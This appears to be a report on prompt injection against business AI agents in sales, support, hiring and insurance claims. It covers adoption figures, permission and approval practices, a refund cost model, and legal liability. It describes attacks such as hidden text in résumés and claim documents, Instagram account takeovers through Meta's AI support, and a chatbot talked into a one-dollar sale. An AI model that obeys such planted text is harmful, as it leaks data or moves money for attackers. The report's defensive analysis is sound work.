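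Identity checks probably explain less. British insurers usually know who their customers are, yet they detected 98,400 frauds in a year, so the risk of being traced clearly doesn't deter everyone. That risk may still deter the trial and error that an injection would need, because a policyholder can't send the same claim twenty times to see what works.

Editing a photograph is also easier for dishonest claimants than prompt injection. An edited photograph can succeed whether a person or a model examines it, and the claimant doesn't have to know which. Prompt injection becomes the better choice only when an insurer gets good at spotting false pictures, or when claimants learn that a language model is approving payments by itself. Criminals who steal customer data have so far also chosen easier methods over prompt injection.

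Some cases could exist without having been disclosed, because breach laws rarely apply when an insurer pays a false claim. Fraud investigators may also record such a case as an altered document without asking whether the hidden text was meant for a machine.

Insurers may also not have looked. They hold large archives of PDFs from claimants, garages and clinics, and could scan them for hidden text as easily as Zhang's team scanned résumés. This would give a first estimate of how common hidden text is in claims, although it would miss visible instructions in a letter or photograph.

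Regulators may get better information before insurers volunteer it. Since March 2026, 12 US states have been testing questions about insurers' AI, either during ordinary examinations or as a separate questionnaire. Each state can add its own questions, so a state could ask whether an insurer has ever found text addressed to its software in a claim.

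## How businesses deploy these agents

Most insurers have kept AI agents in pilots and low-stakes work, while some customer service departments let an agent finish most cases without an employee. It is hard to tell how typical these departments are, because official statistics count firms that use any kind of AI, and most companies that publish figures on agents also sell agents.

### How many firms use AI for this work

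The US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. It asked businesses whether they had used AI "in any of its business functions" in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, around 10% of those asked, and that about 18% of firms were using AI. Larger firms use it more, so the share was higher when weighted by number of employees, at 32% according to the paper's abstract.

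*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) describes a survey that covered 15 business functions, including human resources and customer service. Among the firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, or about 9% of all firms. The next most common uses were strategy (45%) and IT (41%), so customer service and human resources can have reached at most 41% each, or about 7% of all firms.

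These calculations are rough because the question about functions covered six months instead of two weeks, as the wording in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows. They are also upper limits on the use of agents. For example, a firm that uses ChatGPT to write job advertisements counts as using AI in human resources, so the share with an agent that reads applications must have been lower. Only 10.1% of AI-using firms said AI had replaced a task an employee used to do.

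Use has grown since then. Firms had been asked to look six months ahead, and 22% expected to be using AI by then. The share using it reached 21.7% in July 2026, according to a WeWork analysis of the Census data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. Comparisons with older figures are less reliable because until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), and a firm might not have counted an AI helpdesk.

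European figures are similar. In the EU, 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The most common use was analysing written text, at about 12%. In an earlier round of the same statistics, reported in IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies*, over 34% of firms that used AI used it for marketing and sales. In Ireland, 5.4% of all enterprises used AI for marketing and sales in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office.

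None of these official figures separates recruitment from the rest of human resources, or shows how many employers let software reject an applicant.

Surveys by Gartner, a research firm that advises both buyers and sellers of technology, produce much higher numbers. In one, 75% of respondents were piloting, deploying or already using "some form of AI agents", but only 15% were even considering fully autonomous ones. The 75% and the Census Bureau's 18% could both be right, because Gartner's respondents were managers of business software, who tend to work for larger organisations, and its question counted pilots.

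Gartner's customer service surveys are better evidence that service leaders are under pressure to adopt AI than that they are using it. Of 321 leaders surveyed in October 2025, 91% said executives were pressing them to adopt it (Gartner, 2026). A survey of 199 leaders the following spring found that spending on AI had risen 38% while service budgets had risen 2% (Gartner, 2026). Leaders are evidently taking much of the AI money from other spending, and a Gartner analyst says it comes from labour and overheads.

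### Cases that no employee handles

Salesforce runs Agentforce on its own help site and has published more about it than most deployers have about their agents. The company says the agents have handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70% of them without a person. Carter (2026), in *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*, points out that no outsider has audited this resolution rate. Salesforce's UK chief executive has put it at 85%, according to ITPro's *Marc Benioff’s agentic AI gambit is paying dividends*.

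VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load* reports that the company at first celebrated handing only 1% of conversations to employees, then raised the rate to 5% because customers did better. If agents resolve 70% of inquiries and hand over 5%, the remaining quarter are neither resolved nor handed over. Some of those customers presumably gave up or tried again later, though the two figures may come from different periods.

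How a vendor counts those customers matters because Salesforce now sells a ready-made support agent for $2 per resolved case, with no charge if the customer asks for a person or leaves negative feedback. Carter asks who decides that a case was resolved. The pricing may also affect security, since a vendor paid only when its agent finishes alone earns nothing when the agent passes a doubtful request to an employee.

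Other companies report similar rates. Fin, a support agent that Salesforce agreed to buy in June 2026 for about $3.6 billion, resolves 76% of cases on average. At Telepass, an Italian toll-payment company, Agentforce resolves 87% of about 40,000 conversations a week, so no employee would notice a strange request in roughly 35,000 of them.

An agent can talk to most callers and still pose little risk. Florida Prepaid, a college savings programme, has a voice agent greet 75% of callers during business hours, but the agent draws only on public information, so an attacker would gain little by misleading it. Salesforce's ready-made agent comes with tools for answering questions and managing cases, and deployers can extend it to orders, appointments and account tasks. Agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform can also issue credits.

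Salesforce's published totals don't show how many deployers have allowed those actions. The latest total is 7.2 billion tasks in one quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). That figure combines agents with other AI features, so it can't be used to count refunds or account changes.

### Five points of practice

The Census Bureau didn't ask about permissions or approval, so the comparison below relies on product documents, researchers' tests and known incidents. These show what some businesses do but not what is usual.

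| | Sales | Customer service | Hiring | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Anyone who finds the form | Anyone, or only registered customers | Anyone, for a public vacancy | Policyholders, other parties, garages, doctors |
| Identity check before the agent acts | Usually none | Ranges from none to a login | Usually none until late in hiring | A match to a policy, for policyholders |
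| Whose permissions the agent uses | The employee's, or its own connection to the CRM | The customer's, the employee's or a special credential | Unclear | Unclear |
| Actions that need approval | Outgoing email, by default at Salesforce | The deployer chooses | Final screening decisions, at hireEZ | Often the decision on the claim |
| Logs and tests | The submission stays in the CRM | Some vendors log actions and pay for reports of flaws | hireEZ scans for hidden text | Unclear |

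Businesses have the most control over who can submit messages to an agent when they use it for customer service. Salesforce began its own rollout with 10% of logged-in users, according to *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*, so it could trace the first people who tried to mislead the agent. A sales department can't copy this, because a new prospect has no account to log in to.

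Identity checks matter most when the agent can change something, and one check at the start of a conversation may not be enough. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend verifying identity and permission again for each request and using credentials that expire when the job is done.

The least visible choice is often whose permissions the agent uses. Many agents borrow the credentials of an employee or a system, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity. A log would then show that the support agent changed an address, instead of naming the employee whose account it borrowed.

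The agencies say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval. If the agent made that decision, someone could persuade it not to ask.

Salesforce runs every action an Agentforce agent takes through Flow, its older automation software, which leaves a record that a deployer can audit. Carter still advises buyers to ask what the record contains, which permissions the agent inherits and who reviews its actions. David C suggests that reviewers look first for runs of failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an injection and these failures may reveal them before they succeed.

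### The shared advice

Official guidance assumes that someone will eventually mislead the agent. In December 2025 David C described a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because programmers can reduce the risk but not remove it. At worst, an injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

A deployer can check each tool by asking what a stranger could do if they could call it directly. They might use the order-lookup tool to read other people's addresses, so ordinary software should limit it to the logged-in customer's orders. They might also use the refund tool to send themselves large sums, so the software should cap the amount. No wording in a ticket can change either rule. David C says that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model at all.

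Businesses have ignored similar advice before. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, because businesses had by then built databases into their websites without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from language models.

The six agencies largely agree and add that deployers should extend an agent's powers gradually, starting with low-risk tasks. They prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on narrow permissions and human approval but also encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI.

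The US standards institute NIST has been more tentative. Its staff have tested how easily attackers can hijack agents, but in January 2026 it was still asking companies and researchers how to secure agents and measure their security (NIST, 2026).

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued a top ten list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. The first entry in OWASP (2025) is "Agent Goal Hijack", which includes hidden prompts that make an assistant leak data. The list also introduced the principle of "least agency", that an agent should have no more autonomy than its task requires. Least agency goes further than the older rule of least privilege, which limits what a program can access but not whether it acts alone.

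OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications again ranks prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be part of the reason, but one would also expect a low count while criminals have easier methods.

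The evidence is stronger for the list's third entry, "excessive agency", which covers agents with too many tools, too many permissions or too much freedom to act alone. The entry rose from sixth place. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sponsors the project, says in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that this is where expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sells products that address the problem, but the cases at Cline and ServiceNow support the same priority. A deployer who doubts that injection is common still has good reason to limit permissions, because doing so also limits the damage from stolen credentials and the agent's own mistakes.

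Businesses don't always follow the agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Carter's list of the safest first uses includes order checks and appointment changes, which are probably low-risk, but it also includes "basic account tasks", and resetting an Instagram password might have seemed to be one.

### What approval costs

Businesses deploy agents to save time and money, and requiring an employee to approve each action reduces those savings. Salesforce cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to HR Dive. A company that makes such a cut may not have enough people left to check what its agents do.

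Vendors also argue that AI can be safer than a person. When Meta announced its AI support in March 2026, it said the system could prevent account takeovers by connecting changes that "look harmless to a person reviewing the account", 404 Media reported. The takeovers began the following month. Meta's argument has some merit, since software can compare millions of logins and criminals have talked many human employees into giving them access. But a company can have an agent look for suspicious logins without letting it grant password resets.

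In a survey of 3,566 customers, Gartner (2026) found that 50% thought generative AI made service easier, while 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person. Gartner (2026) also found that 31% of service leaders had made or were planning layoffs because of AI, but 85% were giving their human staff more to do. Approving agents' actions could become part of that work.

Approval also fails if people don't read what they approve, as Meta has conceded. TechRepublic's account of the OWASP list describes a chain of failures that ends in "human over-trust". Neither source has data on how often a busy support employee would approve a bad refund without checking it. The risk presumably grows with the number of approval requests, which is a reason to send fewer of them.

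An invented shop, with assumed numbers, shows how this might work. The shop receives 1,500 honest refund requests a month, of which 1,200 are for $50 or less. An employee who costs $30 an hour needs five minutes to check a request properly. Attackers send 200 malicious tickets a month, and 1% of them mislead the agent. Each success earns the attacker the largest refund the agent can give, up to $500. Employees who check properly catch every false request.

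| Refund authority | Staff time | Staff cost | Expected theft | Theft if all 200 tickets work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds up to $500 alone | None | $0 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Agent refunds up to $50 alone, employees decide the rest | 25 hours | $750 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Employees decide every refund | 125 hours | $3,750 | $0 | $0 |

Giving the agent full authority over refunds costs the shop $1,000 a month, much less than checking every refund. Vendors make this argument, and it is a good one on these numbers. Theft would exceed the cost of checking only if more than 3.75% of the malicious tickets succeeded.

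The last column is a reason for caution because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse or share it, as happened with the Instagram method on Telegram. The success rate could then jump from 1% to nearly 100% within days, and an average from quiet months would not predict this.

The $50 limit costs $850 in total, slightly less than full authority, and cuts the worst-case loss by 90%. It works because most refunds are small and most of the possible loss comes from large ones. If half of another shop's honest refunds were above $50, its employees would have to check 750 refunds at a cost of $1,875, and full authority would look cheaper in an ordinary month.

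The shop could spend the same $750 on having employees approve all 1,500 refunds at one minute each. But a minute is too short to compare a ticket with the order history, so this check would be less strict than it looks. Five minutes on each of the 300 largest requests is probably a better use of the money. The agencies likewise advise reserving approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse.

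Ordinary software could reduce the loss further without using any staff time. It could limit each refund to what the customer paid and send the money only to the original card. It could also stop automatic refunds after 80 in a day, about twice the number of honest refunds, which would limit one day's theft to $4,000. But an attacker could use up the 80 on purpose and leave honest customers waiting until an employee stepped in.

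Some actions have no small version that a business could leave to the agent. A customer can lose the whole account if someone changes its email address, so the shop would need to check the customer's identity again and perhaps delay the change, whatever the agent recommends. An email sent to a new address is just as hard to take back, which supports Salesforce's decision to require approval for it by default.

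In hiring, which decisions a recruiter checks matters more than how many. A recruiter who checked only the rejections would miss an applicant who passed because of hidden text in the application, just as a health insurer that reviews only refusals can miss a wrongful approval.

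## Legal liability in each sector

A business can sue someone who deliberately misleads its AI agent. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) lists possible fraud, trade secret, unfair competition and computer access claims. But a lawsuit is of little use against an attacker who is anonymous or has no money. Victims are more likely to seek compensation from the deployer or the vendor, and their chances of getting it depend on what they lost.

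| Loss | Who usually claims against whom | Whether an outsider's manipulation changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen personal data | Customers and regulators against the deployer, sometimes the vendor | Seldom, if better security would have prevented the theft |
| Unauthorised act on an account | The customer against the business that runs the account | Seldom, but the contract may limit the payment |
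| False promise | The customer against the deployer | Yes, if the customer did the manipulating |
| Unfair decision | The applicant against the employer or vendor, or the claimant against the insurer | Not usually, because the employer's or insurer's duties stay the same |

### Stolen data

The United States has no general federal law on data breaches. Every state requires businesses to notify residents after certain breaches, but most state laws cover only listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number. If an agent leaked company names and deal sizes, as in the SalesBleed demonstration, the business would often have no duty to notify anyone. It probably would have to notify customers if the agent leaked identity documents they had attached to support tickets.

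Some states also let victims sue. In California, consumers can claim roughly $100 to $800 each when thieves take certain sensitive data because a business failed to maintain reasonable security. A leak affecting 10,000 Californians could cost the business between $1 million and $8 million, even if nobody could prove a financial loss.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a sales contact's name and work email. A business must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the business must also tell the people affected.

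Meta's handling of the Instagram takeovers illustrates the difference. Meta discovered the attacks on 31 May 2026 and reported them to the attorneys general of California, Maine and Vermont on 5 June, according to Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026). Five days would have been too slow under the GDPR's general rule. Maine gives companies 30 days to notify residents, and Meta's notice on 19 June met that deadline, counting from discovery. Meta offered no identity theft protection, according to the Maine Attorney General's record.

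Europeans can claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, including for distress. In a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the organisation has to prove its security measures were appropriate, although a successful attack doesn't by itself prove they were inadequate. The court also held that a victim's fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as harm.

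A deployer whose agent leaked its customer database would therefore have to explain why the agent could read so much. Official advice such as David C's isn't law, but a claimant could use it as evidence that a careful business would not have relied on a filter alone. The deployer would have a better defence if it had given the agent narrow permissions.

Vendors can be liable too. Under the GDPR, the deployer is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is a "processor", which handles it on the controller's behalf. A processor is liable if it breaks its own duties or ignores the controller's instructions. When both are responsible for the same harm, the victim can recover full compensation from either, and the two companies then divide the cost between them.

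### Changes to a customer's account

Law firms began looking for clients soon after the Instagram breach. Class Action U, a website that recruits claimants, invites affected users to join a class action but doesn't cite a filed case. Web searches in late 2026 found no lawsuit or official inquiry over the takeovers, though either may exist, since regulators often begin inquiries in private.

An older case about hacked Facebook accounts is the best guide to how such a suit might go. Sara Isgur of San Diego lost her account to hackers in June 2023 and could not recover it because they had changed its email address and phone number. In *Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), she accused Meta of breaking promises in its terms of service to work hard on security. She also blamed layoffs in customer support for leaving users with automated systems that didn't help. State attorneys general had noticed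 the same problem. New York's office received 783 complaints about account takeovers in 2023, up from 73 in 2019.

In January 2026 Judge William Orrick dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not identified which promises Meta had broken, but he let them try again (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit*, 2026). He also rejected Meta's argument that its terms definitively ruled out the claims (MLex, 2026). By July he had indicated that the amended claims would probably go ahead (Yuan, *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*, 2026).

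Victims of the Instagram takeovers would have a stronger argument than Isgur on one point, because Meta's own recovery tool sent the attackers the reset links. Isgur's complaint is mainly about Meta's failure to help after strangers had broken in. Meta has also admitted that its code lacked a check.

Even a successful claim might not be worth much. The Facebook terms quoted in the complaint limit Meta's total liability to a user to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year. If the same limit applied to Instagram, and all 20,225 people recovered $100, Meta would pay about $2 million. Courts don't always enforce such limits, and the limits don't bind regulators, who can seek their own penalties.

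Bank customers have better protection. In the US and the EU, a bank must normally refund a payment the customer did not authorise, and a customer who reports it promptly usually loses no more than about $50 or €50. If an injection made a bank's agent send a customer's money to a stranger, the bank would generally have to repay it, even if the attack was sophisticated.

The customer's position is weaker if the attacker deceives the customer instead of the agent. In Blue41's test at Bunq, the assistant displayed a false login request. The bank might argue that a customer who entered a password there was careless, and a customer persuaded to make the transfer themselves might not count as the victim of an unauthorised payment. The customer could reply that the request appeared inside the bank's own app, which would make it much harder to call them careless.

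### A chatbot's false promise

The best-known ruling on a business chatbot came from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply also linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

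Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It held that Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care to keep its statements accurate, had not taken that care, and had caused a loss to Moffatt, a customer who reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Moffatt had no reason to know that one page of the website was more reliable than another.

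The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fare paid and the discounted fare, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company with clear terms and a better-prepared defence might do better. Air Canada referred to its contract terms without submitting the relevant part and offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

Later rulings have mostly concerned defamation, and they differ on whether a warning protects the company. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, partly because the journalist who received the false statement had seen ChatGPT's warnings that its output could be wrong. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, a German court held Google responsible in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries and found that a notice telling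 users to check the information was not enough. Google said it would appeal.

A warning would probably protect a business even less against claims by its own customers. A search company can say that it summarises other people's material, but an airline is the authority on its own refund policy. It would be inconsistent for the airline to offer a chatbot for refund questions and then argue that customers should not have believed its answers.

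Manipulation matters most in this kind of claim. The customer who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to a one-dollar sale could hardly claim to have relied on the offer, because the customer had told the chatbot to agree to anything. Nobody tried to enforce the deal, so no court ruled on it. The result should be different if one customer plants text in a product review that causes the chatbot to make a false promise to another customer. The second customer is as innocent as Moffatt was, and the shop chose to feed reviews to its chatbot.

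Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred a version of Air Canada's argument. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much blame belongs to someone else.

AB 316 prevents a deployer from blaming the software, but after a prompt injection the deployer could still blame the attacker for the harm and the vendor for a weak product. It would have more trouble arguing that the attack was unforeseeable, now that researchers have published so many demonstrations.

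### Workday, Eightfold and rejected applicants

Job applicants rarely have a contract with the employer that rejects them, so they mostly rely on discrimination law. The leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, may decide whether applicants can sue the company that built the screening software as well as the employer that used it. The case does not involve manipulation of the software.

Derek Mobley claims he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. His suit against Workday relies on disparate impact, the principle that a selection method can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if no one intended to discriminate. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' "agent", not that it was the employer.

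In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let that argument proceed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, supported Mobley. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes Lin's decision partly to a wish to stop employers from handing their screening to a company that nobody could sue.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on the theory, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, but they can no longer expect the EEOC's help.

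On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, which people have to choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. Several headlines, including Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, mistakenly called it a class action, which usually includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out.

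The plaintiffs suing Workday now also want certified classes for race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026, Workday lost another attempt to have claims dismissed (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). It had also argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply to it, which the judge called "odd" given that Workday is based there, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

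On 10 November Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective.

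Workday's point about configuration is serious because, if employers set the features up differently, applicants rejected by different employers may have little in common. It also implies that Workday's customers, of which there are more than 11,500, are responsible for their own settings. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 claimants would have to sue individually, and many probably wouldn't. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

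*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that Eightfold, another hiring vendor, produces profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. The plaintiffs rely on consumer-reporting law, which gives people the right to see certain reports about themselves and dispute mistakes. If they win, applicants might be able to find out whether they received a low score or were accused of hiding text.

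### Rules on hiring software

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to make this software accurate and resistant to attack, including to inputs designed to make a model err. Hidden text in a résumé fits that description. Employers will have to keep the system's logs, tell applicants that it is in use and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

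Until then, European applicants rely mainly on the GDPR. It restricts important decisions made entirely by software and, where it allows them, generally gives people the right to ask for a human decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A ranking that a recruiter follows without much thought could be treated the same way, so an employer can't count on avoiding the rule simply by having a person give final approval.

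American rules vary by place.

| Place | Main rule for employers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly independent bias audit and advance notice to candidates | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
| California | Discrimination rules expressly cover automated decisions; four years of records | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Use of AI is no defence to a discrimination claim | 1 October 2026; fuller notices from 1 October 2027 |
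| Colorado | Notices, explanations and human review | 1 January 2027 |

Mills describes Colorado's law as imposing a duty of "reasonable care" and gives February 2026 as its original start date. That duty comes from a 2024 act, which the legislature postponed to June 2026 and then replaced before it took effect, with a law signed on 14 May.

Mills also calls Connecticut the first state to remove the defence that the AI made the decision, but California's AB 316, which isn't specific to hiring, did something similar nine months earlier. Connecticut's law also lets the state's human rights commission consider evidence that an employer tested its software for bias, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence will protect the employer.

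New York City can fine an employer that uses an unaudited tool up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so 30 days could cost up to $44,000. But in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of the audits.

These rules mostly cover bias and disclosure. An employer can pass a bias audit with software that any applicant could manipulate, because the audit compares results between groups and doesn't test how the software handles text hidden in a résumé.

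### Hidden text and the flagged applicant

An employer that misses hidden text in an application may interview or hire the wrong person. The honest applicant who lost the place usually has no claim, since American employers may choose badly as long as they don't discriminate. The employer faces a greater risk if the new employee harms someone. If a care home hired someone who used hidden text to claim a false nursing qualification, a resident injured by that employee could argue that the home should have checked the qualification. The employer can normally dismiss an employee who lied to get the job.

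Rejecting everyone a detector flags creates the opposite risk, which is that some applicants are rejected by mistake. In the hireEZ study, about one in seven alerts from the cheaper detector was wrong. In the US, a wrongly flagged applicant would again have little recourse in most cases. But if the detector flags members of a protected group more often than others, applicants can challenge it as a selection method with a disparate impact.

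Disability is the most obvious concern. Bush and Gray warn that scanned documents and accessibility features can add invisible text for legitimate reasons, and they advise employers to treat an alert as a reason to review the document. A detector that flagged screen-reader text as cheating would penalise people for making their résumés accessible.

A sensible procedure is for the employer to remove the hidden text, have the software assess only what a person can see, and let a recruiter decide whether the hidden part was dishonest. This keeps the trick from helping an applicant without penalizing anyone for a false alarm. The employer also keeps the original and cleaned versions in case of a dispute. Few applications contain hidden text, so this would take a recruiter very little time.

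### Denied insurance claims

A dishonest claimant who misleads an insurer's AI agent mainly harms the insurer, which can demand the money back. Other customers may pay slightly higher premiums but can't sue over it. Legal disputes have therefore concentrated on software that helps insurers refuse honest claims.

The insurer's duty to pay comes from the policy, so manipulation by an outsider shouldn't change it. If the other driver in a collision hides text in a letter and the agent then wrongly blames the policyholder, the policyholder is still entitled to whatever the policy covers. If the insurer refuses to reconsider after the policyholder complains, many US states also allow a claim for bad faith, which can lead to damages above the value of the policy.

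The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, decisions an insurer makes with AI must comply with the same laws as its other decisions, including laws on unfair claims handling. Regulators expect each insurer to have a written programme for managing its AI, to investigate its vendors and, where appropriate, to secure a contractual right to audit them. Regulators can ask to see the relevant documents, but the bulletin doesn't give customers a right to sue.

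Several states have gone further for health insurance, though these laws don't cover claims for car damage. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Texas has banned refusals made by automated systems since September 2025, and an Arizona law requiring a medical director to review such refusals took effect in July 2026.

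The best-known insurance suits are against health insurers. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the families of elderly patients allege that the company relied on an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrode them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the plaintiffs allege that doctors approved batches of computer-selected denials after an average of 1.2 seconds each, which would have allowed almost no human review. Cigna describes its system as simple sorting software.

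In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, alleges that the insurer's fraud-detection software subjected Black customers' claims to more checks and delays than white customers' claims. In September 2023 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed under housing discrimination law. An insurer that starts scanning documents for hidden text could face a similar claim if its alerts delay one group's payments more than another's.

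The only insurance uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The postponement to December 2027 covers these uses too. Claims handling isn't on the list, and neither is car or home insurance. An agent that approves car damage claims is therefore not subject to the act's strictest duties, although general insurance law and the GDPR still apply to it.

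### How vendors and deployers divide the loss

A customer who suffers a loss usually claims against the deployer, since that is the company they know. The deployer may then try to recover the money from its vendor, and how much it gets depends largely on the contract between them. Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees from the previous 12 months. They may also set a higher limit for data breaches or include an indemnity, which is the vendor's promise to cover specified claims by outsiders.

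A hypothetical retailer pays a vendor $2 for each of 5,000 support cases a month, or $120,000 a year. A prompt injection then leaks customer data and costs the retailer $1.5 million in notices, legal fees and compensation. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the retailer can recover at most 8% of its loss from the vendor. A limit of five times the annual fees would raise the maximum to 40%.

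The retailer also has to show that the vendor was at fault under the contract, and vendors tend to describe risky features as the customer's choice. Salesforce attributed the PipeLeak leak to configuration, and Atlassian calls the use of MCP "customer-elected". A deployer would have a weak claim if it had switched off human approval and a much stronger one if it had kept the vendor's default settings, so a record of those defaults is worth keeping.

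Fisher Phillips advises employers to seek contractual assurances from hiring vendors. Bush and Gray recommend asking vendors how their tools separate instructions from supplied content and whether they test for indirect prompt injection. Small businesses have little power to negotiate, but they can still use the answers to choose between products. A contract between a business and its vendor does not limit the rights of a customer or applicant who never signed it.

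The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give some victims a direct claim against the vendor. Member states have to apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and in difficult technical cases they can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm.

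Under the directive, a maker's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. A vendor whose software had a security defect would therefore still be fully liable to an injured customer if a hacker exploited it, and couldn't exclude that liability in its terms.

But the directive covers only injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A family might have a claim if a manipulated support agent deleted their stored photographs, but they would need another law if an agent leaked their address, promised them a false discount or rejected a job application. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to make claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025. The change on 9 December will therefore make little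 difference for most of the losses in sales, support, hiring and claims handling.

### Insurance against the loss

Businesses can insure against some of these losses, but insurers have begun to decide whether to cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, defamation and certain privacy claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that would apply to almost any use of AI.

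General liability policies often exclude data breaches already, so a company that deploys AI support agents depends more on the wording of its other policies. A cyber policy may pay for notifying customers after a leak. Professional liability insurance might cover a claim over a false promise, and employment practices insurance might cover a discrimination claim. A crime policy that covers fraudulent transfers may apply only if the criminal deceived an employee, and the insurer could then argue that an AI agent isn't an employee.

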